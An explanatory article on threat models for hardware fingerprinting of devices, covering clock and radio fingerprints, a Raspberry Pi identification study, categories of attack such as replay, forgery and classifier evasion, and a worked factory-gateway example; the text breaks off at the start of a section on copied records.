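# Threat models for deployed hardware-based identification: copying, forging, changing conditions and evading the classifier

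## What is a hardware fingerprint, and how does a deployed system use it?

A hardware fingerprint is a set of measurements that differs between devices of the same model because of small variations in manufacturing. For example, two processors of the same model run the same program and return the same answer, but one takes very slightly longer. Two Wi-Fi chips send the same packet, but their waveforms differ by an amount that receiving equipment normally corrects and discards. An identification system records these differences for every device on a list, and a classifier (a trained model that turns measurements into a device identity) later matches new measurements to an entry on that list.

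*Physical-Layer Identification (Advanced)*, a Tampere University course page on recognising devices by their radio signals, lists uses including access control, detecting unauthorised devices and tracing malicious activity. It also warns that the same technique allows tracking without the user's consent. *Clock Around the Clock* (Sanchez-Rola, Santos and Balzarotti, 2018) adds another use, tying a software licence to one machine. The operator of a sensor network wants the device that reports a temperature to be the one the operator installed, not a replacement using its name and password.

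### Where the differences come from

Digital circuits are timed by a clock, which usually gets its frequency from a quartz crystal. Crystals with the same nominal frequency each deviate from it slightly, by different amounts. The time a processor needs for an instruction is the number of clock cycles times the length of a cycle, so the crystal's error affects the timing of everything the processor does. Measuring that error requires a second oscillator, because a slow clock slows the processor's own timer by the same proportion as its instructions.

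Suppose the processor's clock has nominal frequency f₁ and relative error e₁, and an independent timer has f₂ and e₂. The number of processor cycles per tick of the timer is then

f₁(1 + e₁) / ( f₂(1 + e₂) ) ≈ (f₁ / f₂) × (1 + e₁ − e₂)

The ratio f₁ / f₂ is the same for every machine of the model, but the difference e₁ − e₂ varies between machines. If this difference is ten parts per million, a 3 GHz processor gains or loses 30,000 cycles per second relative to the timer, and software can count them.

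An early version of this idea, published by Salo in 2007, compared processor cycles with the time a sound card took to digitise a signal. It needed about an hour of measurement and did not distinguish all 38 computers tested. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues developed a much quicker method. They called an ordinary system function, the random-number generator, 50,000 times and timed it using the computer's date-and-time interface, which runs on a different clock from the processor. To compare two fingerprints, they took the most frequent timing for each input on one machine, looked for it among the other machine's timings, and then did the same in reverse. If at least half of the comparisons matched, they attributed both fingerprints to the same machine. They tested the method on two groups of 176 and 89 PCs with identical hardware and disk images. It distinguished every machine from the others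 in its group and matched each machine to itself across three runs ten minutes apart.

A radio transmitter offers more to measure. An oscillator supplies the carrier frequency, a mixer shifts the message up to that frequency, and a power amplifier drives the antenna. Each part sits slightly off its specification. Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security*, write the signal that arrives from transmitter k as

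y(t) = R( h(τ, t) ∗ Fₖ(x(t)) ) + n(t)

Here x is the intended signal, Fₖ is the distortion added by the transmitter's hardware, h is the path through the room, with its echoes and losses, R is the distortion added by the receiver's hardware, and n is noise. The symbol ∗ denotes convolution, which blends delayed copies of the signal. The distortions in Fₖ are small enough for the receiver to compensate for them, so they don't disturb communication. Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by these distortions, extracting them before the receiver's compensation removes them.

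Only Fₖ belongs to the device, but the classifier trains on y, which also contains the other terms, and nothing in the training forces it to rely on Fₖ. This problem affects the best current results, as discussed below.

The two cases also differ in what takes the measurement. With radio, an outside receiver does, whereas with clocks, software on the device measures the device and reports the result. This matters a good deal for security because anyone who relies on the clock report also relies on that software.

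### From enrolment to a decision

Every such system starts with enrolment, in which the operator records reference measurements from each device and trains the classifier on them. The system can then perform identification or verification. Identification is a one-to-many comparison that determines which enrolled device this is. It suits an inventory or a search for the source of a rogue transmission. Verification, which a login needs, is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether the device is the one it claims to be.

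It also matters whether strangers can turn up. In a closed set, every device that the system will ever meet is an enrolled one. In an open set, unknown devices may appear and the system has to be able to reject them. Most research on radio fingerprinting has studied the closed set, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the usual classifier fits it neatly. Its last layer produces one number zₖ per enrolled device and converts these into probabilities:

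pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The probabilities assigned to the enrolled devices always add up to one, so even measurements from a device that isn't enrolled produce a most likely candidate, sometimes with a high probability.

The usual remedy is an acceptance threshold, a minimum score that a device must reach to be accepted. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine devices. Kong and Chen (2024), in *CSI-RFF*, show that this approach can work well under good conditions. They enrolled Wi-Fi cards mounted on a mobile robot, with a strong signal and the robot in the receiver's line of sight. They used anomaly detection, which tests only whether a measurement fits the genuine device, without trying to identify which other device it might come from. With 15 cards, and 20 measurements combined into each fingerprint, they detected close to 99% of attacks with no false alarms.

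### The Raspberry Pi system from end to end

*Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system for identifying Raspberry Pis, cheap single-board computers common in sensor networks. It is a useful example because the researchers built the system and then attacked it in several ways. Their 2022 preprint has the same design and baseline figures.

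The data come from a measurement program that some of the same researchers published separately in *LwHBench* (Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2022). They ran it for 100 days on 45 boards with identical software images: fifteen Raspberry Pi 4, ten Pi 3, ten of the older Model B+ and ten Pi Zero. The boards were in identical cases in one laboratory room. The program produced a little under 2.4 million vectors, each containing one full round of measurements on one board.

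A vector holds 215 timings after the timestamp and temperature are removed. Nine are for the processor (fixed-length pauses, a hash, two kinds of random number and a Fibonacci number), three are for the graphics unit, three are for the memory, and 200 are for repeated reads and writes on the storage card. The program never uses a component to time itself. It counts graphics-unit cycles while the processor works, and uses processor time for everything else.

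This resembles the two-clock method, except that most of these boards have a single crystal. Circuits called phase-locked loops multiply its frequency to drive the various components. With a shared crystal, e₁ and e₂ in the formula above are equal and cancel. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the multiplying circuits, but concede that a difference can come from either the measured or the measuring component, which makes it hard to say where in the chip the imperfection lies. On the Pi 4, the cycle count for a 120-second pause does cluster around a different value for each board, but the physical origin of these differences is less clear than for the PCs.

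A computer's ordinary activity can easily mask differences this small, so the program needs to run with little interference. The researchers fixed the components' clock frequencies, gave the measuring process top priority, reserved one core for it on multi-core boards, and turned off the random placement of data in memory. They also restarted each board after every 800 vectors. The group had found in earlier work that without such isolation, identification becomes unstable when conditions on the device change. However, the device's real work cannot use the reserved core, and the LwHBench paper warns that fixed memory placement makes some attacks on the device easier.

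The board then sends its data to a server, which trains the classifier and later uses it to identify boards. The classifier processes vectors in groups of ten, in time order. Each group passes through a recurrent layer (an LSTM), which carries information from one vector to the next, and then a convolutional layer, which detects local patterns in the LSTM's output. The final layer has 45 outputs, one per board. The researchers used 80% of the data for training and tuning and 20% for testing, without shuffling.

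Their results use two standard measures. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of a genuine device's samples that the classifier assigns to that device. Precision is the share of samples assigned to a device that really came from it. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The table gives average F1 for the better classifiers in the comparison. "Windowed statistics" are the minimum, maximum, mean and median over stretches of 10 to 100 vectors, which the group had used in an earlier study.

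| Classifier | Vectors per decision | F1, raw timings | F1, windowed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 | 0.857 | 0.743 |
| Simple neural network | 1 | 0.890 | 0.675 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 1 | 0.909 | 0.746 |
| Recurrent network | 10 | 0.935 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 0.943 | 0.686 |
| Recurrent and convolutional | 10 | 0.960 | 0.708 |

The combined network reached an average F1 of 0.96. The lowest true positive rate for any single board was 0.80, so the network attributed about one in five of that board's samples to other boards. The second number is more useful to an operator, since an average over 45 devices can hide one that the system keeps getting wrong. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at 0.50, so a board passes if the network correctly identifies at least half of its samples. All 45 boards pass by at least 0.30.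 The 0.5 threshold in the PC study applied instead to the similarity of two fingerprints.

The score of 0.96 is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The 45 boards belong to four models, which are trivial to tell apart. In the LwHBench paper, a simple clustering method without labels produced four clusters whose sizes exactly matched the four models' sample counts. The hard part is distinguishing the ten or fifteen boards of one model. The test is also closed-set, with the same 45 boards in training and testing. The combined network may owe part of its lead over XGBoost to receiving ten vectors as input instead of one. XGBoost had already reached an F1 of 0.97 on this dataset in the LwHBench paper, under a different set-up that included temperature among the inputs.

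Collecting the data is also slow. The pauses in each vector last 1, 2, 5, 10 and 120 seconds, 138 seconds in total, so a group of ten vectors takes at least 23 minutes to collect. The size of the dataset, about 53,000 vectors per board in 100 days, fits that pace. A share of samples requires several groups. A system like this is too slow to authenticate logins, but it can check overnight that the right boards are still in place.

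### Why not use a serial number or a key?

Any device can send a serial number, because it is just text. A certificate is better, because the device must also prove that it holds the matching private key. On a small computer, however, that key is often stored in a file on the storage card, so anyone who copies the whole card gets both the certificate and the key. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues want to close this gap. If someone puts the copied card into another board, the name, password and certificate will all be right, but the timings will be those of the other board, at least as long as the measuring software reports the real timings.

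Zhang and colleagues give a different reason. Cheap wireless devices may lack the power and processing capacity for public-key cryptography, and shared secret keys are hard to renew across a large fleet. A receiver can fingerprint a transmitter without modifying it, so the method also covers devices already in the field.

A key stored in a protected chip is a stronger alternative to a hardware fingerprint than a key stored in a file. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge, the chip computes an answer that requires the key, and the key never leaves the chip. The answer is either right or wrong, so the verifier needs no threshold. An old answer doesn't work for a new challenge, and after a theft the operator can revoke the key and issue another. A hardware fingerprint has none of these properties by itself. Its measurements vary from one run to the next, so the check has to tolerate some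 mismatch. They are also not secret; a radio, for example, reveals its imperfections in every packet it sends. If someone copies a fingerprint, the operator cannot give the device a new one without changing the hardware.

Like fingerprints, physical unclonable functions exploit manufacturing variation, but they do so through a component whose variation yields a cryptographic key or a response to a challenge. One well-known type uses memory cells that settle into a chip-specific pattern of ones and zeros at power-up. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues leave these functions aside because they require extra hardware or low-level changes to hardware or firmware. A fingerprint uses parts the device already has, which is the main argument for fingerprinting. It makes most sense as a second check alongside a key, which is how Kong and Chen present their system. Baseline accuracy does not measure how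 well fingerprinting holds up against someone who copies a fingerprint, forges one, changes the device's conditions or misleads the classifier.

### Telling identical devices apart in 2026

The Raspberry Pi data are from the winter of 2021–22, and their baseline is now outdated. Other results from that time showed how much accuracy depends on the hardware. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues cite a 2022 study of GPUs by Laor and colleagues in which accuracy ranged from 32.7% to 95.8% across nine sets of identical devices.

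Some newer systems avoid the hard case of telling apart two devices of the same model. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes a method that fingerprints a processor from within a web browser. The method reaches up to 95% accuracy at deciding whether two fingerprints come from the same device, but the paper leaves distinguishing two phones of exactly the same type to future work. *Device Fingerprinting with Peripheral Timestamps* applies the two-clock idea to the timing of keystrokes and reports 87.35% verification accuracy among 100,000 devices after about two minutes of typing. Those devices belonged to ordinary users, so most pairs presumably differed in model.

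Two studies of data-centre graphics processors compare chips of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) covers 24 Nvidia H200 chips, rented through a cloud provider, with 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Two runs on the same chip usually resembled each other more than runs on different chips did, but occasionally one chip's runs differed a lot, so a single run is a weak basis for rejecting a chip. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports perfect separation of two L40 cards. Their average waiting times for data were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the pattern across each chip's processing blocks was quite different, partly because the two chips have different blocks disabled. However, the study compared only two cards, and they ran different drivers.

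The main current benchmark for a larger set of identical devices is a radio dataset, *SMoRFFI*. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,000 frames from each of 123 Wi-Fi devices of the same model, because they regard identical devices as the worst case for radio fingerprinting. A random forest, a fairly simple classifier, identified the sender with 89.06% accuracy. A single receiver, 50 centimetres from the transmitter, made all the recordings.

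*What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (Han, 2026) reanalyzes these recordings and finds a problem that no classifier can fix, which is that each device was recorded in only one session. Any peculiarity of the room or receiver during that session affects all of the device's data, so it appears in both the training and test sets however the data is split. Han's classifier identified the correct device among 122 in 38.1% of cases, about 46 times the rate of chance. This does not refute the 89% figure, because Han used a small set of generic features and at most 60 packets per device. Both results show that recordings of different devices can be told apart, but neither can show how much of the difference comes from the devices rather than the sessions.

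Han also tested whether classifiers learn the hardware family as well as the individual unit. On WiSig, a Wi-Fi benchmark with four generations of chips, grouping the devices by their real generation gave a stronger signal than any of 999 random groupings of the same sizes, even on devices the classifier had never seen. Location may explain some of this, because the generations were also in different places on the test grid. The result is still a reason to discount accuracy figures from mixed fleets, including the 45 Raspberry Pis.

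SMoRFFI recorded each of its 123 radios in only one session, so its 89% is best read as accuracy within a session. To find out whether accuracy holds across sessions, a study would need to enrol each device in one session and test it in another, preferably weeks later. In smaller studies that did something close to this, Sanchez-Rola and colleagues still recognised their test machines after one and two months, and Kong and Chen saw stable fingerprints over about 14 months of collection.

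## Where can a deployed system be attacked, and what must each attacker know?

The accuracy figures above come from tests in which nobody interfered with the devices, the data or the classifier. A threat model lists the ways somebody could interfere and the knowledge and access each one requires. Operators use it to decide which attacks to test for and which to leave to other safeguards. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues wrote a short threat model for their Raspberry Pi system, covering every stage from the chip to the identification decision.

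### Four threats

In their 2022 preprint, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues limit their threat model to a system that is "already trained and deployed". This excludes poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad samples in the training data. The journal version leaves that sentence out and mentions poisoning in its introduction, but its threats and experiments also concern only a trained system. An attacker can target either the hardware that produces such a system's measurements or the classifier that evaluates them.

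In fingerprint eavesdropping, the attacker reads a device's genuine measurements and presents them from another device. The attacker can read them on the device, on the network or on the server. The attacker needs little knowledge of how the fingerprint is produced, because replaying the measurements doesn't require understanding them.

Fingerprint forgery means constructing new measurements that resemble those of a chosen device. The components of a Raspberry Pi and their frequencies are public, but the attacker also needs thorough knowledge of the measuring program and of the values that make up a fingerprint. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues expect the attacker to proceed by trial and error or brute force. This could be slow on their system, where a group of ten vectors takes at least 23 minutes to measure. If the server refused data that arrived faster than a board can produce them, an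 attacker would get about sixty attempts a day.

Context manipulation changes the conditions under which genuine hardware runs, such as its temperature, its load or the number of interruptions from other programs. The device may then become unrecognisable, or its measurements may resemble those of another device. The threat model specifies that the attacker can influence these conditions, but not how much the attacker must know, which varies widely with the goal. Anyone can warm up a circuit board, but shifting its timings to match those of a particular other board would presumably take a very good understanding of both boards.

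In evaluation evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the deployed classifier gives the wrong identity. This requires either knowledge of the classifier, such as its architecture and parameters, or enough access to submit samples and see the results. The journal version adds that an input prepared against one classifier sometimes misleads another, in which case the attacker could succeed without access to the deployed one.

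### Where the categories overlap

In the journal version, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues report one spoofing experiment. They altered timings from several boards so that the classifier would attribute the timings to a different board of the same model. The attack was white-box, meaning that the attacker knew the classifier's internals. The researchers describe it as both forgery and evasion because it produces false fingerprints that fool the classifier.

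By definition, however, a forger must know how the measurements arise, while an evader must know the classifier. The experiment gave the attacker complete knowledge of the classifier, so an operator can learn little from its result about an attacker who has studied the measuring program but never seen the classifier. Such attackers may well be more common, since the program is on every board and the classifier is on a server.

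A good forgery resembles the target's real measurements, so it should pass as the target with any competent classifier that has learned to recognise it. An evasive input only has to make one particular classifier return the target's identity, and it may look nothing like the target's real data. The experiment measured only which identity the classifier returned, so it is best read as a test of evasion, and forgery remains untested on this system.

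Every attacking board in the experiment was enrolled, so the classifier had already learned to recognise it under its own name. This corresponds to one member of the fleet posing as another, for instance after an intruder has taken over a sensor. The threat that motivated the system was a copied storage card in an unfamiliar board. The classifier would not have been trained on that board, so the result might be different.

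Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues did not test eavesdropping. They assume that encrypting all communications and running all processes with the highest privileges prevents it. This assumption creates a problem for the rest of their model, because the same defenses should also block attackers who submit altered measurements. The boards measure themselves and send the numbers to a server, so such an attacker has to get in somewhere between the measuring program and the classifier, which is the path that encryption and privileges protect. If these defenses keep out an attacker with a copied vector, they should also keep out one with an altered vector, and if they fail, eavesdropping is a threat again.

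The paper acknowledges that an attacker could tamper with the system despite its isolation, and it mentions interference with data collection as a possible route for the spoofing attack. It therefore assumes that the attacker can tamper in the evasion experiment but not when it considers eavesdropping. Assuming the same tampering in both cases would be more consistent, and a copied vector would then surely be the easier thing to submit.

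For radio fingerprinting, encryption doesn't help even in principle, because a receiver can measure a transmitter's imperfections equally well on an encrypted packet.

The four categories are named on different bases. "Eavesdropping" describes how the attacker obtains the data and "forgery" describes what the attacker makes, while "context manipulation" is named after the thing that changes and "evasion" after the component that fails. None of the names describes a goal. Because the bases differ, the categories inevitably overlap. For example, someone who cooled a substitute board to make it pass for another would be both manipulating the context and producing a forgery. The list is still useful as a reminder of which threats to consider, but it is less useful for tracking which have been tested, because one experiment can count under two categories while one of the threats behind them remains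 untested.

### The attacker's goal

An attacker's two main goals are impersonation (being accepted as another device) and disruption (preventing a genuine device from being recognised). They should be listed separately in a threat model because a higher acceptance threshold makes impersonation harder but disruption easier. If the operator of the Raspberry Pi system raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75, an attacker trying to disrupt the weakest board would have to lower its true positive rate by just over 0.05 instead of 0.30.

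An intermediate goal is to be accepted as any enrolled device. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) point out in *Replicating the Signature*, an attack study on Bluetooth radios, that this is easier than imitating a chosen device. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues consider only attacks on a chosen identity, arguing that nothing else makes sense for spoofing. That is right for a login, where the attacker has to claim a particular name. A gateway that admits any device it recognises is more exposed, because an intruder can pick the identity that is easiest to imitate.

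### What the attacker can reach

Access is a separate matter from knowledge. Someone may know from a published paper exactly how a classifier works and still have no way of sending it anything. Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *To See or Not to See*, a survey of device fingerprinting, drew up a table of the assumptions behind an attack, which works well as a form to fill in:

| Assumption | Options |
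|---|---|
| Effect on the victim | Any wrong identity, a chosen identity, or "blinding" (disabling the device or its sensors) |
| Knowledge of the classifier | White-box or black-box |
| Physical access to the legitimate receiver | Yes or no |
| Access to its database | Yes or no |
| Radio path while preparing the attack | None, simulated or real |
| Radio path in the test | None, simulated or real |
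| Legitimate transmitters active | Yes or no |
| Other sources of interference | Yes or no |

These options allow 864 combinations, and a success rate measured under one may not hold under another. Feng and Sehatbakhsh recommend a demanding combination for future work: a chosen identity, a black-box classifier, no access to the receiver or database, real radio paths throughout, and legitimate transmitters on the air at the same time. They call the existing attacks they reviewed "largely unrealistic", since most took place in simulation and needed a lot of access to the fingerprinting model. The survey also found a detailed discussion of spoofing for only two of the systems that identify devices by stray electromagnetic emissions.

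The table has no line for knowledge of how the fingerprint is generated, which is the main requirement for forgery in the four-threat model. Because the table is for radio, it also leaves out who controls the measuring software. An operator of self-measuring devices would have to add both.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui go further into one part of this, the difference between the receiver and the classifier. The usual labels, white-box and black-box, refer only to the classifier. In a radio system the classifier sits behind a particular receiver, which adds its own distortion to everything it picks up. They therefore define three classes of access:

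- With full access, the attacker has both the victim's receiver and its classifier.
- With limited access, the attacker controls the receiver but not the classifier. Recordings from the receiver can train a surrogate model, the attacker's own stand-in for the real classifier.
- With no access, the attacker has neither, and trains the surrogate on recordings from a different receiver in a different place.

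The difference between limited access and no access matters because of domain shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The surrogate is trained on signals from the attacker's receiver, while the real classifier is trained on signals from its own. Even if both are accurate, they can classify an unusual signal differently.

The name "no access" is slightly misleading, and "no access to the verifier" would be more exact. The attacker still has to capture transmissions from the target, and training a surrogate also requires correctly labelled recordings of other devices. Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained their classifiers on 2,000 frames from every device. In their experiments, some of the attacker's recordings were made over the air from two metres away, but others were made through a cable, which in practice would require having the devices in hand.

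The term "black-box" also has two meanings, and a table of results that gives only the term could mean either. Albousayri and Hamdaoui use it for an attacker who sees the classifier's output scores. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define it more broadly in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to cover attackers with minimal or no knowledge, who may or may not be able to query the model. A person outside the factory fence who never learns whether a signal was accepted is a black-box attacker under NIST's definition, but has less than black-box access under the narrower one.

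### Direct injection and physical delivery

Even an attacker with perfect knowledge has to deliver the attack. Researchers test attacks either by direct injection, feeding altered data straight to the classifier, or over the air, transmitting a signal that the victim's receiver picks up. Albousayri and Hamdaoui, who test both methods, note that most earlier studies used direct injection.

The formula for a received signal shows what injection leaves out. With direct injection, the attacker chooses y, the input to the classifier. Over the air, the attacker chooses only the signal xₐ to be sent, and the classifier gets

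y(t) = R( hₐ(τ, t) ∗ Fₐ(xₐ(t)) ) + n(t)

Here Fₐ is the distortion from the attacker's own transmitter and hₐ is the path from the attacker's position to the receiver. The attacker is trying to imitate device k's distortion Fₖ with a transmitter that adds Fₐ, and the room, the receiver and the noise then change the result further. A success rate from direct injection therefore does not estimate what would happen over the air. But if an attack fails even when the attacker controls the classifier's input exactly, there is little point in building the transmitter.

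The distinction applies differently to a self-measuring system like the Raspberry Pi one, because software on the board supplies the classifier's input. An attacker who controls that software can submit any number to the classifier, so the direct-injection test is fairly realistic for that attacker. It is not realistic for an attacker without that control. Security then depends on how well the software and the connection keep intruders out, which no test of the classifier can measure.

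An attacker could also work physically, leaving the software alone and trying to make a different board run with the target's timings. None of these studies tried this. It looks far harder than submitting false numbers because the timings in a vector cover four components, and a high success rate with altered data doesn't measure how often the physical attack would succeed.

### What older threat lists add

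Designers of fingerprint and iris scanners faced the same problem decades ago. *An analysis of minutiae matching strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) outlined the potential security holes in a biometric login. *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences* (Roberts, 2006) reproduces a list of eight attack points from the early work of Ratha's group, which follow the data from the sensor to the decision. The table pairs each point with its rough counterpart in a system like the Raspberry Pi one.

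| Attack point in a biometric system | Counterpart in a self-measuring system | Nearest of the four threats |
|---|---|---|
| Fake body part at the sensor | Substitute board, or changed conditions around a board | Context manipulation |
| Replayed recording | Old timings, sent again | Eavesdropping |
| Overridden feature extraction | Altered measuring software | Context manipulation |
| Modified feature vector | Constructed or altered timings | Forgery, evasion |
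| Overridden matcher | Replaced classifier | None |
| Modified stored template | Changed enrolment data or classifier parameters | None |
| Template modified on its way from storage | Parameters changed while the server loads them | None |
| Overridden final decision | "Accepted" written in after the classifier has run | None |

Half the points of attack fall outside the four threats, and all of these are at or behind the classifier. An intruder who can overwrite the final decision doesn't need a fingerprint. These are ordinary break-ins, and a paper on fingerprinting can reasonably leave them to computer security. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave attacks on the platform under an AI system to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. An operator's threat model still has to include these break-ins, because an attacker will use whichever attack is easiest.

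Later biometric lists grew to 20 attack points and 22 possible vulnerabilities. Roberts found them too complicated for practitioners and proposed separately analysing who attacks, at what point, and which weakness they exploit. The attackers include authorised users, some of whom do damage by mistake. In a 2005 survey of New Zealand organisations that had suffered computer incidents, 60% reported incidents from outside and 70% from inside. The figures are old and aren't about sensors, but a sensor fleet also has insiders, such as the technicians who install and replace the devices, and the four-threat model doesn't include them.

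Roberts also lists false enrolment, where someone registers under a false identity and the system then confirms it. The four-threat model excludes this because it happens before deployment. That boundary is clear in a laboratory, but in a working fleet, sensors break and the operator enrols new ones after deployment. The Raspberry Pi classifier has one output per board, so adding a board means changing the final layer and retraining. Each replacement therefore requires a new enrolment, which makes poisoning possible again.

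Attackers can degrade a sensor with heat, light or dust. Such attacks are usually noticed quickly, which is sometimes the intention, because staff then switch to backup procedures they seldom practise. If a gateway falls back on a password whenever the fingerprint check fails, an attacker with a stolen password only needs to make the check fail and doesn't have to forge a fingerprint.

Presenting a fake at the sensor requires little technical knowledge, according to Roberts, and encryption and digital signatures don't stop it because the attack happens before the data enter the system. The same is true of a radio receiver, which processes any signal that reaches its antenna. It is less true of the Raspberry Pi system, where a convincing physical fake would be hard to produce.

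In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive machine learning models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Keeping these properties separate avoids most of the overlap in the four-threat model. The white-box spoofing experiment, for example, is a deployment-stage attack that violates integrity, requires control of the test data and assumes full knowledge, whether or not it also counts as a forgery.

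The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Four affect how the system is built (control of the training data, the training labels, the model and the source code). The other two are control of the test data and the ability to submit queries. The taxonomy also defines white-box knowledge more broadly than usual, including adaptive attacks, in which the attacker takes the defences into account. A threat model should state separately whether the attacker knows about the defences.

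Context manipulation fits this scheme badly. A person with a heater changes the measurements without handling the test data. If the system rejects a sensor as a result, availability is lost, but the availability attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe work through poisoning or through inputs that use up a model's time and energy. Eavesdropping also fits badly, because NIST's privacy category concerns information that leaks from a model, including its training data, while an eavesdropper gets a radio's fingerprint from its signal, with no model involved. The privacy category does cover a threat that the four leave out. A leak from the classifier could expose the enrolled fingerprints, which are the identification system's training data.

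### A factory gateway as an example

Suppose a factory has forty temperature sensors built on single-board computers. Each sensor measures its own hardware and sends the timings to a gateway, which compares them with the fingerprint enrolled under the name the sensor gives. The gateway forwards temperatures from sensors that pass the check to a cooling system, which acts on them, and blocks the rest. The table fills in the missing columns for this plant, and its last row covers an attack outside the four threats.

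| Threat | Goal | Entry point | Knowledge | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint eavesdropping | Impersonation | Connection to the gateway, or stored measurements | Little | Read genuine timings and submit them under the sensor's name | Cooling system acts on false temperatures |
| Fingerprint forgery | Impersonation | Timings reported by a substitute board | Thorough: the measuring program and the sensor's usual values | Control of the substitute's software and a connection to the gateway | Substitute takes the sensor's place |
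| Context manipulation | Disruption | Surroundings or workload of the genuine sensor | Little: which conditions affect the timings | Reach the sensor or run programs on it | Gateway blocks a genuine sensor |
| Context manipulation | Impersonation | Surroundings or workload of a substitute board | Very thorough: how conditions shift its timings, and where the target's lie | Control of the substitute and a connection to the gateway | Substitute takes the sensor's place |
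| Evaluation evasion, white-box | Impersonation or disruption | Input to the classifier | The classifier's internals | Submit altered timings, or alter a genuine sensor's | False temperatures, or a blocked sensor |
| Evaluation evasion, black-box | Impersonation or disruption | Input to the classifier | None of the internals | As above, and see the outputs many times | False temperatures, or a blocked sensor |
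| Changed enrolment record | Impersonation | The gateway's list of devices | How staff add a sensor | An administrator's account | Gateway treats an intruder's board as genuine |

Context manipulation appears twice in the table because its two goals, disruption and impersonation, have almost nothing in common. Disruption is probably the easiest attack listed, while impersonation is among the hardest. Disruption requires no knowledge of the classifier and perhaps only a few minutes next to the sensor, although how well it works would have to be tested.

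A better classifier can stop only some of these attacks. In the eavesdropping row, the gateway receives genuine timings that are old and come from the wrong place. The classifier is right to recognise them, so its error rate is irrelevant. Training the classifier to resist altered inputs addresses the evasion rows and perhaps crude forgeries. Ensuring that every vector is fresh and comes from unmodified measuring software would help against eavesdropping, forgery and evasion. Neither measure protects the list of devices from a dishonest administrator.

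The consequences of disruption depend on how the system responds to losing a sensor, which is set separately from the fingerprinting. If a cooling system switches to full power, the disruption wastes electricity. If it keeps using the last known temperature, a batch could be ruined or a machine damaged. The operator can change this rule in an afternoon, and doing so may do more good than months of work on the classifier.

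The description should also include when the check runs. If the factory ran it only at night, an intruder who swapped a board in the morning would have the rest of the day before any of these rows applied.

If the same factory used radio fingerprinting, its table would be different. Anyone within range could attempt impersonation through the gateway's antenna. The attacker's access would be classified using Albousayri and Hamdaoui's three classes, and the forgery row would have to include whether the attacker had recorded the sensor with the gateway's receiver or another one.

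### A threat model with two assumptions

*CPU-Auth*, dated June 2024, describes a browser-based method for fingerprinting a processor. In its example, a bank stores the fingerprint of a customer's phone and asks for a new measurement when a purchase looks suspicious. The threat model assumes only that the attacker has the customer's card details and everything else needed to start a purchase, and that the attacker was not present when the customer registered the phone, so the stored fingerprint is correct.

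Both assumptions are sensible, and the four-threat model leaves the one about registration implicit. But the paper does not specify what the attacker knows about the fingerprinting method, where false data could enter, or what access the attacker has to the classifier. The fraudster in this example doesn't try to imitate the phone. The evaluation likewise represents different devices by pairing recordings with others chosen at random, so it measures how often an impostor gets in by chance.

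The method is open to replay, as the paper acknowledges in its list of future work. An attacker who intercepted a fingerprint on its way to the bank could send it in place of a new measurement. This is the fingerprint eavesdropping described above, the threat that requires the least knowledge. An attacker who already has a customer's card details, perhaps through malicious software on the phone, might not find it hard to obtain a fingerprint too. Asking where the data could be copied would have brought replay into the threat model from the start.

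*CPU-Auth* also has less data behind its best accuracy, 95%, than it appears to. It collected over 50,000 recordings, but only 225 devices supplied the two or more needed for a comparison. The validation set contained 9,448 pairs of recordings, processed in batches of 64, leaving 40 in the last batch. All twelve scores for the three neural networks are exactly what a test on 40 pairs would produce. The best network's scores correspond to recognising all 18 pairs from the same device and wrongly accepting two of the 22 pairs from different devices. The scores therefore probably describe only the last batch. If so, even the rate at which the network accepts a wrong device by chance is very uncertain.

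### Does AI reduce the expertise an attacker needs?

The knowledge column describes what an attacker has to find out about a system. Expertise is the skill to use that knowledge, and AI tools could plausibly reduce how much skill an attack requires. Neither Albousayri and Hamdaoui nor *CPU-Auth* measures this effect. Feng and Sehatbakhsh discuss generative AI at some length, but as a component of the attack that learns to imitate a signal, and they don't measure the skill of the person using it. To measure the effect, a study would have to give people with similar backgrounds the same task, equipment and access, and let only some of them use an AI assistant.

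Evaluation evasion required only modest programming skill even before current AI tools. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues ran their attacks with ready-made versions from a public software library. Their attacker also had the classifier itself and a way to submit data to it, which a real attacker might lack. AI assistance might help more with forgery, which mainly requires a thorough understanding of a measuring program, because AI models are good at explaining code. The physical requirements are less likely to get easier, since someone still has to put a receiver within range of the sensor or a heater next to it.

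## What can an attacker do with a copied fingerprint?

An attacker can copy a hardware fingerprint as a digital record or as a recording of a radio signal. The attacker can present a digital record unchanged, such as the list of timings that a sensor in the factory example sends to its gateway. To use a recorded radio signal, the attacker has to send it again through a transmitter with its own imperfections. Danev (2011) points out in the doctoral thesis *Physical-layer Identification of Wireless Devices* that replaying a sampled signal can never be as exact as replaying bits, because the hardware and the radio path both add some randomness.

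### Copied records

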